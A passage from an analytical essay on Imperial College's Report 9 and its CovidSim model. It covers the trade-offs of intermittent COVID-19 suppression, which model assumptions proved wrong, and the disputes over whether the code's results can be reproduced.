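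*Lessons from being challenged by COVID-19* (2020) is much more pessimistic, concluding that alternating policies are very hard to make work, perhaps unrealistic. In its simulation, distancing goes on and off in a ten-day cycle and R swings between 0.8 and 4.16, averaging about 2.5, which is far too high to suppress the epidemic. The conclusion is right for equal periods on and off with an R above 4 in the open periods, since bringing the average down to 1 would require closure 94% of the time. Report 9's policy avoids the problem by basing the length of each closure on hospital numbers. It also starts from a much lower R0, and a higher one would have meant less time open.

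### What the triggers change

The formula includes R but not the number of infected people. Halving 100,000 infections takes as long as halving 1,000, so a government that waits for a high trigger spends the same proportion of time in closure as one that acts early, but with many more people ill throughout. De Nicolao and colleagues write that stabilising an epidemic at 100,000 infected people instead of 100 requires the same restrictions and kills 1,000 times as many people.

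CovidSim's results follow this pattern closely. At an R0 of 2.4 with all four restrictions, raising the on trigger from 60 to 400 increases deaths from 8,700 to 39,000, but only reduces the time the restrictions are in force from 78% to 71%. Immunity probably explains part of that reduction. At an IFR of 0.9%, 39,000 deaths imply 4.3 million infections, or nearly 7% of the population. If 7% of people are immune, both values of R fall by 7%, and in the example above the time in force drops from 75% to 66% by the end of the two years.

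On these numbers, a higher trigger is a very bad choice, because it adds 30,000 deaths and gives only about seven more weeks without distancing over two years. The team did not test a trigger below 60. A very low one would be harder to operate, because the weekly count would be small and vary a lot by chance.

The off trigger matters less. These are the deaths with all four restrictions at an R0 of 2.4, when the government lifts distancing and reopens schools at different fractions of the on trigger:

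| On trigger | Reopen at 25% of it | Reopen at 50% | Reopen at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8,700 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 200 | 24,000 | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| 400 | 39,000 | 46,000 | 51,000 |

Reopening sooner means that each new wave starts from a higher level, so more people catch the virus over the two years. According to the report, a lower off trigger makes each period of distancing longer but does not change the proportion of time that distancing is in place. This is possible because there are fewer closures. If R is 0.8 and infections fall by about 3% a day, cases take 45 days to drop to a quarter of their level and only nine to drop to three quarters. The open period after the longer closure is longer in the same proportion, since cases have further to climb before they reach the on trigger again.

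De Nicolao and colleagues used the same reasoning to argue for closing first. They compared a cycle that opens and then closes with one that closes and then opens, keeping the number of open and closed days the same. Opening first multiplies infections by the peak number of infected people divided by the starting number. If the number of infected people quadruples before the government acts, waiting leads to four times as many deaths for the same time under restrictions.

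Their evidence comes from Israel, which went through something like both cycles, one after the other, between 30 August and 16 December 2020. The formula predicted 3.6 times as many deaths in the cycle that began with opening, and they reported a ratio of 3.7, with about 1,600 deaths compared with 440. This match with a real epidemic supports the formula, but less strongly than it seems to. They calculated the deaths by multiplying recorded cases, 190,000 and 52,000, by a single fatality rate, so the comparison only tests the prediction about cases. It also covers only one country over 108 days, and the researchers chose the period because it resembled their two cycles.

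When schools stay open, the on trigger has little effect on deaths, which rise from 85,000 to 98,000 at an R0 of 2.4 and fall from 47,000 to 44,000 at an R0 of 2.0. General distancing on top of isolation and quarantine brings R only to around 1, so it does little to drive infections back down, whenever it starts.

In the package without school closure, distancing is also in force for less time when R0 is higher, 56% to 68% of the time at an R0 of 2.6 compared with 94% to 96% at 2.0. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that a lower R0 means less time under restrictions, which is true of the packages with school closure. The likely reason for the difference is that more people become immune without school closure, which slows the spread. The 110,000 to 120,000 deaths at an R0 of 2.6 imply that about a fifth of the population has caught the virus. In the model in *COVID-19 epidemic control using short-term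 lockdowns for collective gain* (2021), open periods likewise lengthen as the number of susceptible people falls, until lockdowns are no longer necessary. A government that chose this package would get its extra open time by letting millions of people catch the virus, which is closer to mitigation than to suppression.

### What the two years mean

The predicted deaths are those that occur within two years. Nothing changes in the simulation at the end of that period, and no vaccine arrives. *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) examined CovidSim's 940 inputs and lists many of its vaccination settings among those that COVID-19 runs do not use. The paper's own runs of the policy cover deaths up to day 800, counted from 1 January 2020, which is about 10 March 2022.

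With an on trigger of 100 and an R0 of 2.4, the model predicts 13,000 deaths. At an IFR of 0.9%, that is about 1.4 million infections, or roughly 2% of the population, which leaves 98% susceptible when the simulation ends. At 1.4 million infections every two years, it would take more than 50 years for 58% of people to become immune, the level that holds R at 1 without restrictions. Even the highest prediction with all four restrictions, 48,000 deaths, would leave more than 90% of people susceptible.

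Comparing 13,000 deaths with 510,000 fairly measures the lives saved only if an effective vaccine reaches most people, above all most older people, by about the end of the second year. If a vaccine came sooner, fewer people would die than the model predicts. If it never came, most of the 497,000 deaths that the policy appears to prevent would only be postponed. The 250,000 deaths predicted for the best mitigation package, by contrast, cover the whole epidemic, provided immunity lasts.

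Report 9 warned that the first vaccines might not work very well, but it did not estimate how likely a vaccine was to arrive. Ferguson told the Inquiry that he recalls no serious discussion at SAGE of when vaccines might become available until late March or early April 2020, after the government had changed course.

If only deaths from the virus count, intermittent suppression can be defended even though a vaccine might not arrive. A government that gave up after two years could still switch to mitigation, and on the report's figures the total would be around 263,000 deaths, hardly more than if it had chosen mitigation at the start. In the meantime, doctors might have found better treatments and hospitals might have added beds.

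### What happens if the restrictions end early

Ferguson and colleagues also simulated a single five-month period of suppression starting in late March 2020. In the simulation, infections rise again once the restrictions end in September, and a new epidemic peaks later in the year. The better the restrictions work, the larger this later epidemic is. They warned that if a government abandoned intensive restrictions altogether, the rebound might be comparable in scale to an epidemic with no interventions.

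The rebound would also be fast. If a government with a trigger of 100 reopened at 25 intensive care cases a week and dropped every restriction for good, including isolation and quarantine, all 5,000 intensive care beds would be full within about seven weeks. Filling them takes about 3,500 admissions a week, 140 times as many as at reopening. At an R0 of 2.4, infections double roughly every four days, so a 140-fold rise takes about a month. Another two or three weeks pass between infection and intensive care.

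Before the team proposed intermittent suppression, it had modelled a single period of restrictions. The MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis' *Timing and local triggering of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2020), a paper for SAGE dated 5 March, tested restrictions that each county would start when its own intensive care cases reached a set level and end after two months. At an R0 of 2.4, using all four of Report 9's suppression measures in this way cut total deaths in the model by 2% if counties acted at the first intensive care case in a week, and by 15% if they waited for 20. Extending the measures to three months changed neither figure.

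Eleven days later, the same four restrictions, switched on and off for two years, cut predicted deaths by 92% to 98% at the same R0. The effect of an early start also reversed. Acting early saves fewer lives when a country closes only once, because the epidemic then happens after the restrictions end, but it saves more when the country is prepared to close again. Ferguson likewise told the Inquiry that under mitigation a government can wait until a month or so before the peak, but under suppression it should always act as early as possible.

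Other modelling also predicted a rebound. Fortune (2020) reported on a Harvard model in which 20 weeks of distancing led to a later peak as high as in an uncontrolled epidemic. The researchers explained that the distancing had worked so well that "virtually no population immunity was built", and they thought on-and-off measures might be necessary until 2022. Rice and colleagues ran CovidSim with all four restrictions for 91 days from late March and enough early infections to match the deaths Britain had recorded by 9 April. In their simulation, only about 10% of people caught the virus in the first wave, and when the restrictions ended the country was in much the same position as in March.

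## Which of the model's assumptions were wrong, and did it matter?

In his statement to the Covid Inquiry, Ferguson listed eight limitations of Report 9 and said he stood by its fundamental conclusions. Some of the limitations were errors about the virus. These errors did little to weaken the finding that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals, because predicted demand was so far above capacity. Intermittent suppression had much less room for error, because it works only if each closure pushes R clearly below 1, and a modest mistake about how easily the virus spreads is enough to prevent that.

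### How fast the virus spread

The Imperial team assumed an R0 of 2.4 and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. Once hospitals began to report admissions reliably, in the week of 16 March, the team estimated that it was between 2.8 and 3. Ferguson attributes part of the gap to a mutation that the Wuhan virus lacked but that was present in the strain that dominated Europe's first wave. Higher estimates already existed when the team wrote the report. Davies and colleagues pooled studies published before 26 February and got a central estimate of 2.7, above the highest value Imperial tried, with a range of 1.6 to 3.9.

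Underestimating R0 makes little difference to the predicted deaths in an epidemic that nobody tries to stop. Raising R0 from 2.4 to 2.6 in CovidSim adds 40,000 deaths to the 510,000, since most people catch the virus either way. Mitigation leaves R above 1 at any of these values. The error matters more for suppression. Ferguson says that with R0 near 3, only the strictest package in the report could have brought R below 1.

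Even that package would have left very few open periods. At an R0 of 2.4, R was 1.6 between closures and 0.8 during them, and the formula for the share of time in closure gave 75%. Scaling both values in proportion to an R0 of 2.8 raises them to 1.87 and 0.93, and the share to 93%. At an R0 of 3 they become 2 and 1, so closures only hold infections steady and schools never reopen.

The real lockdown reduced transmission more than the simulated closures did. According to Ferguson, R fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 in spring 2020, under a stay-at-home order stricter than any package in the report. With R at 0.65 during closures and an R0 of 2.8 to 3, the formula gives closures 71% to 74% of the time, close to what Report 9 predicted. This assumes that isolating the sick and their households would still have cut R by a third between closures. If so, Report 9 was about right on how much of the two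 years a country would spend closed, but underestimated how strict the closures would have to be.

The team also underestimated how far the epidemic had already spread. They matched the simulation to the 20 deaths recorded by 14 March, but hospital data soon showed that many more people were infected than this implied. By 22 March, weekly intensive care cases had passed 400, the highest trigger for suppression the team had tested. The error matters little if the epidemic runs its course, but it made the report's suppression figures too low for a country whose epidemic was as advanced as Britain's.

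### Children and schools

In CovidSim, a child catches the virus as easily as an adult, but household studies soon suggested that children catch it less easily. *The role of children in the spread of COVID-19* used test results from everyone in 637 households in the Israeli city of Bnei Brak. Apart from the first case in each home, 25% of children and 44% of adults tested positive. The tests missed more infections in children than in adults, but not enough to explain the difference.

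*Estimating the impact of reopening schools on the reproduction number of SARS-CoV-2* used survey data on how often people of each age met in England to find the level of child susceptibility that best reproduced the R implied by case numbers. For late July to 10 October 2020, that level was 44% of an adult's susceptibility. Starting from 10 June gave 31%, and other date ranges gave between 20% and 37%. The exact figure is uncertain, but every estimate is far below the 100% that Imperial's model assumed.

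Soon after the first wave, it was less clear whether young children were less susceptible to infection. *Modeling strict age-targeted mitigation strategies for COVID-19* cites a survey of the Italian town of Vò, where none of 234 children under ten tested positive, and British data that showed no significant difference in infection rates among young children. Ferguson now accepts that children under 14 were less susceptible to the original strain, but adds that variants from Alpha onwards infected younger children more efficiently.

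The model overstated how much children spread the virus, which made school closure look more effective than it was. R0 is estimated from how fast the epidemic grows, so if children transmit less than assumed, adults must transmit more, and distancing among adults has a larger effect. The model therefore predicted too few deaths for the packages that closed schools and probably too many for the one that kept them open. The predicted gap between 8,700 and 85,000 deaths at a trigger of 60 is likely to be much too wide.

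Later events loosely fit this. England kept schools open in its November 2020 lockdown and still got R below 1, though not as low as in the spring. Safety measures that schools had introduced by then helped, while the spread of Alpha made the lockdown look less effective than it was. Ferguson himself thinks that closing primary schools did little in the first wave, and that closing secondary schools and universities did about as much as SAGE had expected.

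The same error affects the mitigation results, though less obviously. The best mitigation package saves lives because younger people catch the virus and become immune while the over-70s limit their contact with others. The researchers who modelled age-targeted strategies warned that their own results depended on younger people being able to contribute more of the population's immunity than older people. If small children rarely catch the virus, more adults have to catch it to reach the same level of immunity, and adults are more likely to die. This error alone would make the 250,000 deaths predicted for the best package somewhat too low.

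### Hospitals and care homes

Report 9 assumed that 4.4% of infected people would need a hospital bed. Ferguson says the share in Britain's first wave was closer to 3%. Intensive care stays were also much shorter than the ten days assumed, especially for patients who died. The number of occupied beds is roughly daily admissions multiplied by the average stay, so both errors inflated predicted demand. If 3% went to hospital and the average stay in intensive care was only five days, the predicted peak under the best mitigation package would fall from 60,000 intensive care beds to about 20,000, which is still four times surge capacity. Ferguson thinks the short stays partly reflect hospitals rationing beds, so the need may have been greater than they suggest.

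Under intermittent suppression, the same error increases deaths because the government uses new intensive care cases to decide when to act. On the report's figures, 100 of these cases correspond to about 7,600 infections. If 3% of infected people go to hospital and 30% of those still need intensive care, 100 cases correspond to about 11,100 infections. The government would then start each closure with nearly 50% more infections, and deaths over two years would rise by a similar proportion, from 13,000 to about 19,000 for a trigger of 100. A government that noticed the error could correct for it by choosing a lower trigger.

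None of the models that SPI-M-O's members used before 23 March, including Imperial's, represented care homes or infections caught inside hospitals. Ferguson attributes this to a lack of time and a lack of data on care home residents and transmission rates. His team added care homes in May. Report 9 also assumed that every severely ill person would go to hospital, but more than 3,000 people died of COVID-19 in private homes during the first wave, and many more died in care homes. Pawson (2020), in *The coronavirus response*, describes how one measure undermined another when hospitals discharged elderly patients without testing them, which spread the virus in care homes.

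Leaving out care homes matters most in the suppression scenarios. In an uncontrolled epidemic, most care home residents would probably catch the virus, and the average IFR already accounts for their age. When a government shuts down social life, staff still have to wash and feed residents, so the virus keeps spreading among the people it is most likely to kill. Infections fall, but a larger share of them are fatal. Many of these residents die without entering intensive care, so their deaths don't count towards the ICU admissions that trigger suppression.

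### Was the virus less deadly than the team thought?

Soon after Report 9 appeared, a group at Oxford University led by Sunetra Gupta published a model in which much of Britain might already have had the virus. The group fitted a simple epidemic model to deaths in Britain and Italy, and let the share of people vulnerable to severe disease vary. The smaller that share, the more people must already have caught the virus to account for the same deaths.

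Early deaths alone could not show how many people had been infected. If 1,000 people will die from the infections so far, an IFR of 1% means that 100,000 have caught the virus, and an IFR of 0.003% means that 33 million have, or half the country. Deaths rise at the same rate in both cases until the second epidemic starts to run out of people to infect. In the group's scenarios, the share already infected ranged from 5% to about half. Gupta said that if the higher figure was confirmed, fewer than one in a thousand infected people would need hospital treatment, compared with 44 per thousand in Imperial's model.

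Sunetra Gupta told the Financial Times that she was surprised by the "unqualified acceptance of the Imperial model". The science communication researcher Kris De Meyer pointed out that Gupta's own study had shown only that the data could fit a scenario in which half the country had been infected, not that this had happened.

Tim Harford, an economist who writes for the Financial Times, replied with evidence from people who were tested whether or not they felt ill. Several of the evacuees from Wuhan who tested positive had no symptoms, but the Oxford scenario implied that a large majority would have none. In Vò, half the positive cases had no symptoms. This is evidence against the Oxford scenario but doesn't rule it out, because a virus can cause symptoms in half the people it infects and still send very few of them to hospital. The evacuation flights are better evidence when used as Imperial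 used them, to estimate how many people in Wuhan were infected and therefore what share of them died.

Gupta had also called for immediate antibody surveys. REACT, a set of large surveys run from Imperial College, found antibodies in about 6% of adults in England in the early summer of 2020, far too few for half the country to have been infected by March.

The surveys also gave a direct way to check the IFR, by dividing deaths in the first wave by the number of people who had caught the virus. Ferguson cites estimates from four studies, one of which gives figures with and without care home deaths:

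| Estimate for the first wave | IFR |
|---|---|
| REACT, England, without care home deaths | 0.9% |
| REACT, England, with care home deaths | 1.43% |
| American, French and British collaboration, England | 1.41% |
| Imperial's own cross-country study, England | 1.07–1.18% |
| Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, UK, mid-April 2020 | 1.57% |

He describes these as broadly compatible with his team's early estimate of 0.9% (range 0.4% to 1.4%). That is generous, since three of the figures lie above the range, though two only just. If anything, Report 9 slightly underestimated how deadly the virus was in the first wave. Antibodies fade, so a survey can miss some past infections and overestimate the IFR, but Imperial's correction for this only lowered its figure from 1.18% to 1.07%.

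The model assumed a constant infection fatality rate (IFR) for two years, but the actual rate fell after the first peak as treatment improved and hospitals came under less strain, rose in the winter with Alpha, and fell again once people were vaccinated. Long suppression would have delayed many infections until doctors could treat them better, so on this point the model overstated deaths.

John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, argued for a much lower IFR. In March 2020 he used data from the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship on which the virus had spread in February, to estimate an American IFR of about 0.125%, with a range of 0.05% to 1%. Ferguson had looked at the same ship and doubted that it was a fair guide, because its passengers were affluent and unusually healthy for their age, and had the best medical care in Japan. Later in 2020 Ioannidis estimated a median IFR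 of 0.23% from antibody surveys in 51 places around the world.

A median for the world is a poor estimate for Britain, because many of the places it covers have far younger populations and the IFR rises steeply with age. In the places with the most deaths per head, including Britain, Ioannidis's own median was 0.57%. Ferguson reports that excess deaths in Bulgaria came to 0.25% of the population in November and December 2020 and another 0.2% between March and May 2021. Unless other causes account for many of those deaths, the IFR there must have been at least 0.45%, even if every Bulgarian caught the virus.

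### What a lower fatality ratio would have changed

In a simulated epidemic that runs its course, the IFR barely affects how many people catch the virus, so deaths are proportional to the IFR. Hospital demand is likewise proportional to the share of infected people who need a bed. Ferguson says this was clear to SAGE and SPI-M-O but that the team could have spelled it out in the report. The team did write that the ranking of the policies hardly changed for IFRs between 0.25% and 1%.

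The table applies this scaling to the results for an R0 of 2.4, on the assumption that the need for intensive care falls in proportion to the IFR.

| IFR | Deaths, no measures | Deaths, best mitigation package | Peak intensive care beds, best mitigation package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 510,000 | 258,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.5% | 283,000 | 143,000 | 33,000 |
| 0.3% | 170,000 | 86,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.23% | 130,000 | 66,000 | 15,000 |
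| 0.1% | 57,000 | 29,000 | 6,700 |

Surge capacity was about 5,000 intensive care beds, which is why Ferguson says mitigation would have overwhelmed the NHS even at an IFR of 0.3% or lower. On these numbers he is right, and he would still have been right at Ioannidis's global median IFR. Everyone who needed an intensive care bed could have had one only if the IFR were below about 0.08%.

A lower infection fatality rate could still have changed the choice. At 0.3%, a government would have been weighing two years of repeated closures against 86,000 deaths and a few terrible months in hospitals, and the decision would have been much closer than with 258,000 deaths.

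Under intermittent suppression, deaths don't fall in proportion to the virus's lethality, because the trigger is a count of intensive care patients. If the virus were half as likely to kill people and half as likely to put them in intensive care, a trigger of 100 intensive care cases would be reached after twice as many infections, and about the same number of people would die. Ferguson and colleagues reported that the policy was robust to the share of cases needing intensive care, as this trigger would imply, but they didn't show the results. A milder virus would have allowed the government to let more people catch it, which would build up immunity slightly faster.

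### Immunity

In CovidSim, anyone who recovers is immune until the simulation ends. The evidence for this was thin in March 2020. Ferguson and colleagues relied on a personal communication about Flu Watch, a study that tracked respiratory infections in the same people over time. The study suggested that someone who had caught a seasonal coronavirus was very unlikely to catch the same strain again in that season or the next. On 10 March, Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh University, reminded colleagues that immunity might be partial, temporary or non-existent (email thread *SPI-M*, Riley, 2020).

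Immunity faded, and the Omicron variant infected many people who had already had the virus. Suppression hardly depends on the assumption that immunity lasts, because it leaves so few people immune, about 2% in two years with a trigger of 100. Mitigation depends on the assumption completely. If immunity wears off, the 250,000 deaths are only those from the first epidemic and more epidemics will follow, although people who have recovered or been vaccinated are less likely to die the next time.

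A different argument about immunity favoured mitigation. The usual threshold for herd immunity, 1 − 1/R0, assumes that everyone is equally easy to infect. Gabriela Gomes and colleagues argued in 2020 that people vary greatly in how likely they are to be infected, and that models that ignore this overestimate how many will catch the virus. The people who are most susceptible or have the most contacts catch it first. Those who remain are harder to infect, so the epidemic slows sooner.

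Suppose that susceptibility follows a gamma distribution with an average of 1 and a coefficient of variation C, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. When a share S of the population has not yet caught the virus, the average susceptibility of those people has fallen to S^(C²). If people behave as normal, R is then

R = R0 × S × S^(C²) = R0 × S^(1 + C²),

and it reaches 1 when the share infected is

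1 − (1/R0)^(1/(1 + C²)).

With no variation, C is 0 and the herd immunity threshold at an R0 of 2.4 is the usual 58%. It falls to 35% when C is 1 and 16% when C is 2. At an IFR of 0.9%, infecting those shares of Britain's population would kill roughly 340,000, 210,000 and 94,000 people, respectively.

CovidSim has some of this variation, because simulated people differ in their households and workplaces, but it gives them all the same biological susceptibility.

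The mathematics is sound, so the dispute is over the value of C, which nobody had measured in March 2020. About 13% of adults in London had antibodies after the first wave, yet the city had another large epidemic that winter. This fits badly with a herd immunity threshold in the teens, although Alpha, which spreads more easily, drove much of the second wave. A threshold somewhat below 58% is plausible. It would lower the deaths predicted for mitigation and for doing nothing, but would barely change those predicted for suppression, because hardly anyone gains immunity under that policy.

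### People who change their own behaviour

The introduction to Report 9 says that people were "highly likely" to change their behaviour without government orders, but in the simulation people never become more cautious on their own. Ferguson explained that nobody had a validated way to quantify such a response.

Pawson, who studies how social programmes work in practice, objects more broadly that such models treat behaviour as a fixed response to a stimulus, whereas real people "comply, they resist, they learn, they grow weary, they change their minds". The objection is fair, but the direction of the error differs between scenarios. Frightened people reduce their contacts before any order, so the prediction of 510,000 deaths with no measures is too high. The prediction of 5,600 under intermittent suppression is too low, because the policy needs the same compliance in its second year as in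 its first week, and people tire and break the rules.

Steven Riley, a member of the Imperial team, did model a spontaneous response. His first draft, written on 1 March, compared 464,000 deaths in a rapid wave with 148 if Britain suppressed the virus at once. Ferguson did not want to publish it as an official team report and suggested a journal. On 10 March Riley sent a new version to SPI-M-O, and SAGE considered it on 16 March as an appendix to Riley (2020), *Low critical care capacity and high severity of COVID-19*.

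His model is simple, with no age groups or geography. It has 66 million people, an R0 of 2.0 and 5,000 people infectious at the start. The IFR is 1% while intensive care has room and 5% once it is full. He assumed that when people saw that hospitals could no longer treat them, they would cut their contacts enough to bring R down to about 1. Mitigation had already lowered R, so this would take a further fall of only 23%. Infections would then stay roughly steady, intensive care would be full for 18 months, and the country would still be well short of herd immunity.

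The last column of this table replaces his 5% with the IFRs that follow from Report 9, which are about 1% if hospitals cope and 1.56% if everyone who needs critical care dies.

| Scenario, first 18 months | Infections | Deaths, Riley | Deaths at an IFR of 1–1.56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything | 53 million | 2.65 million | 530,000–830,000 |
| Mitigation goes to plan | 35 million | 1.74 million | 350,000–540,000 |
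| People cut contacts when intensive care fills, R about 1 | 9.2 million | 446,000 | 90,000–140,000 |
| The same, but R falls only to 1.1 | 16.9 million | 834,000 | 170,000–260,000 |
| People react only at twice intensive care capacity | 16.7 million | 807,000 | 170,000–260,000 |
| Suppression | 274,000 | 2,670 | 2,700 |

Riley's 5% was surely too high, since it exceeds even the share of infected people Report 9 expected to need a hospital bed. But his infection counts matter for judging Report 9, because they show how far a frightened public might lower the toll without any order. If his mechanism is right, the realistic alternative to suppression was perhaps 90,000 to 260,000 deaths in the first 18 months, with hospitals full throughout, and more deaths afterwards because most people would still be susceptible. Suppression still leads to far fewer deaths from the virus, but the difference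 is much smaller than a comparison with 510,000 suggests.

Ferguson disagreed with Riley. He thought it plausible that the IFR would rise in an overwhelmed NHS, but found the size of the rise hard to defend in detail. He also doubted that voluntary caution would stretch an epidemic by a year or more, because past epidemics had not gone that way. Riley replied that the past was a poor guide, because in 1918 most of the world could not read and nobody had television. He added that people had changed their behaviour sharply in outbreaks of SARS, MERS and Ebola once they knew the danger.

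Ferguson and Riley also differed over the role of advisers. Ferguson told colleagues that SPI-M should set out the choices rather than advocate one of them. Riley told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he had an evidence-based opinion and that it was unfair to call it advocacy (*Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 17 October 2023*). At the same hearing, he stressed that his graph of people repeatedly cutting and resuming their contacts was a scenario, which he did not expect to play out exactly. In the emails of 11 March, Ferguson called the outcome Riley had modelled unlikely. He thought it much more likely that the government would lose its nerve and impose additional measures, which it did within two weeks.

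Ferguson accepts that people did change their behaviour and that the IFR did rise under pressure, though by less than Riley assumed. He points to Bulgaria as evidence that waves were still short. Bulgaria lifted most of its restrictions by autumn 2020 and brought few back, and its epidemic surged and subsided within about two months. But Bulgaria also supports Riley's argument. If 0.25% of the population died and the IFR was around 1%, only about a quarter of Bulgarians had caught the virus when the wave turned. That is well short of 58%, so something other than ordinary herd immunity stopped it. Public caution is an obvious candidate, along with varied susceptibility. A second deadly wave followed within months.

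By 16 March Riley was also considering policies close to the one in Report 9, which he co-authored. He described cycles of strict measures that would keep intensive care about half full, and compared them with holding infections very low throughout. In both cases R must average about 1 for 18 months, so he argued that the high-infection version could not cost less than the low-infection one, subject to a proper economic analysis. Report 9's results for high and low triggers support his argument.

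## Can the results be reproduced, and how uncertain were they?

In spring 2020 many critics of Report 9 attacked CovidSim, the program behind it. They often treated three separate questions as one: whether the code was well written, whether it reproduces the published numbers, and whether those numbers are reliable. Untidy code may reproduce the published numbers every time, and those numbers can still be wrong about the epidemic.

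### The quality of the code

On 22 March 2020 Ferguson tweeted that he had written the program more than 13 years earlier to model influenza pandemics. *Critique software, but understand the constraints it's written under* (Chue Hong and Hettrick, 2020) quotes his description of it as "thousands of lines of undocumented C", a programming language. In late April Imperial released a version that Microsoft, GitHub and the video game developer John Carmack had helped to clean up, but it did not release the original.

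The harshest criticism came from David Richards and Konstantin Boudnik of the software company WANdisco. Boland and Zolfagharifard (2020) reported their views in the Sunday Telegraph, in *Modelling behind lockdown was an unreliable buggy mess, claim experts*, and the paper also printed an article by Richards and Boudnik. One file contained 15,000 lines, which they thought should have been split into 500 files as a matter of good practice. Without that split, nobody could test the parts one at a time, and a change in one place might alter results elsewhere. They also believed that the program could give different answers from the same inputs, which would make it "fundamentally unreliable". Some of their criticism was careless. They mistook the language for Fortran, perhaps because Carmack had remarked that parts of the code looked like a machine translation from it.

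The most serious complaint was that CovidSim gave differing answers. The model uses random numbers to determine whether a contact passes on the virus. A random number generator produces them in a fixed sequence set by a starting number, called the seed. Modellers run several seeds and average the results, since each seed should give a different epidemic. Rerunning the model with the same seed should reproduce the same epidemic, but sometimes it didn't.

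Researchers at Edinburgh University found one cause by making two runs that were identical except that the second loaded the simulated social network saved by the first. The results were quite different because the program used its random numbers differently when it loaded a network than when it built one, which had much the same effect as changing the seed. A developer supplied a fix. The output also depends on how many threads, or parallel streams of work, the computer uses. According to the MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis' *COVID sim* page, runs of the released version match if both the seeds and the number of threads are the same.

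The bug in the random seed was a real fault, but it had little effect on averages over many runs. Rice and colleagues found that changing the random numbers shifts total deaths and demand for intensive care beds by around 5%, and the date of the peak by about five days. David Davis, a Conservative MP, raised the bug in Parliament. Graeme Ackland, one of the Edinburgh researchers, calls it "irrelevant" on the University of Edinburgh's *COVID‑19 Modelling & Epidemiological Analysis* page.

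People who worked on the code or studied the dispute were mostly less harsh than Richards and Boudnik. Carmack said that the program did better in automated checks than a lot of more modern code, and that the bugs were generally in parts that the runs did not use. Michael Wooldridge, head of computer science at Oxford University, wrote in Communications of the ACM that the criticism of the team's software practices was perhaps justified but that the code was "not fundamentally flawed". His more substantial objections included that outsiders could find some assumptions only by searching the code, and that the work was not peer reviewed before publication. Other members of SPI-M usually did review methods and data quickly, according to *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK*, but outsiders could not see those reviews.

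Chue Hong and Hettrick defended the Imperial team by arguing that universities judge researchers on their publications, so few have the training or time to write tidy software, and that attacking those who release their code will discourage others. This explains the state of the program but doesn't make it more trustworthy. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) argues, more usefully, that anyone who adapts a model to a new purpose should justify its use there, including the old parameter values. CovidSim's split of transmission between homes, schools and workplaces was based on influenza and similar infections, so this criticism would apply even if the code were perfect.

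Imperial's spokesman told the Telegraph that the team rejected "the partisan reviews of a few clearly ideologically motivated commentators". He added that several groups with different models had reached the same conclusion, and that the case for lockdown rested on the virus being highly transmissible and having an IFR above 0.5%. This is a good defence of the predicted half a million deaths, which a one-line equation nearly reproduces. It is a weaker defence of the figures on intermittent suppression, because they depend on how triggers, delays and closures interact in the program.

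### Rerunning the published tables

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, checked those figures, among others, in May 2020. He had co-founded CODECHECK, a project that reruns the computer code behind scientific papers. Imperial supplied the input files, which Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon (2020) published as *CovidSim Report 9*. The files cover the report's main British tables for both mitigation and two years of intermittent suppression. Eglen reran all the simulations on a Cambridge computer with help from Kacper Kornet, according to Cambridge's Department of Applied Mathematics and Theoretical Physics. CODECHECK (2020) published its certificate on 29 May.

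His output was identical to the files Ferguson had produced with the released version. He found that the differences from the numbers printed in March were "mostly under 5%", according to Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*. The released version uses slightly different population data and now gives the same results from the same seeds. It also averages ten runs, whereas each number in Report 9 came from a single simulation.

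A single run is a less reliable basis for the suppression figures than for the others, because chance matters more when few people are infected. One more or one fewer cluster can change when a closure starts. With all four restrictions, an on trigger of 60 and an R0 of 2.4, Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths. The released version, averaged over several runs, gives 9,500, or 9% more.

The certificate covers only the computing. Eglen "did not review the epidemiology", according to the University of Cambridge, and Chawla (2020), in *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts*, made the same point in Nature. He also did not run the original program. A team led by Peter Coveney, a chemist and computer scientist at University College London, got access to that version and reproduced Report 9's results exactly on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, but could not do so on a Linux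 machine. So the published numbers came from the program, and Richards and Boudnik were right that the original could give different answers on different computers.

### How closing schools can add deaths

Ken Rice, Ben Wynne, Victoria Martin and Graeme Ackland, physicists at Edinburgh, used the released program to study Report 9's puzzling result that adding school closure to the best mitigation package lowers the peak but raises total deaths. They kept the March 2020 parameters, averaged ten runs of 800 days for the whole United Kingdom, and lifted the main restrictions after 91 days. In their manuscript, Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of school closures on COVID mortality*, separate the first wave, while the restrictions were in force, from the whole simulation. These are the results when restrictions start after 100 intensive care cases in total:

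| Package | Peak beds, first wave | Peak beds, whole epidemic | Deaths, first wave | Deaths, whole epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case isolation, household quarantine, distancing by the over-70s | 62,000 | 62,000 | 177,000 | 262,000 |
| The same with school closure | 33,000 | 51,000 | 75,000 | 357,000 |
| Case isolation, household quarantine | 87,000 | 87,000 | 252,000 | 355,000 |
| The same with distancing by everyone | 8,000 | 115,000 | 21,000 | 440,000 |

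Closing schools prevents 102,000 deaths in the first wave and leads to 197,000 more afterwards, mainly once the over-70s stop distancing.

Total deaths can rise even if no more people catch the virus, because the IFR differs so much by age. On Report 9's figures, a million infections among teenagers cause about 60 deaths and a million among people in their seventies cause 51,000. In a population of about 70 million, shifting just under two million infections from teenagers to people in their seventies would therefore be enough to cause the extra 95,000 deaths.

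Children confined at home might also infect older relatives. The Edinburgh team tested this by increasing household contacts by up to 100%, which made almost no difference to the result.

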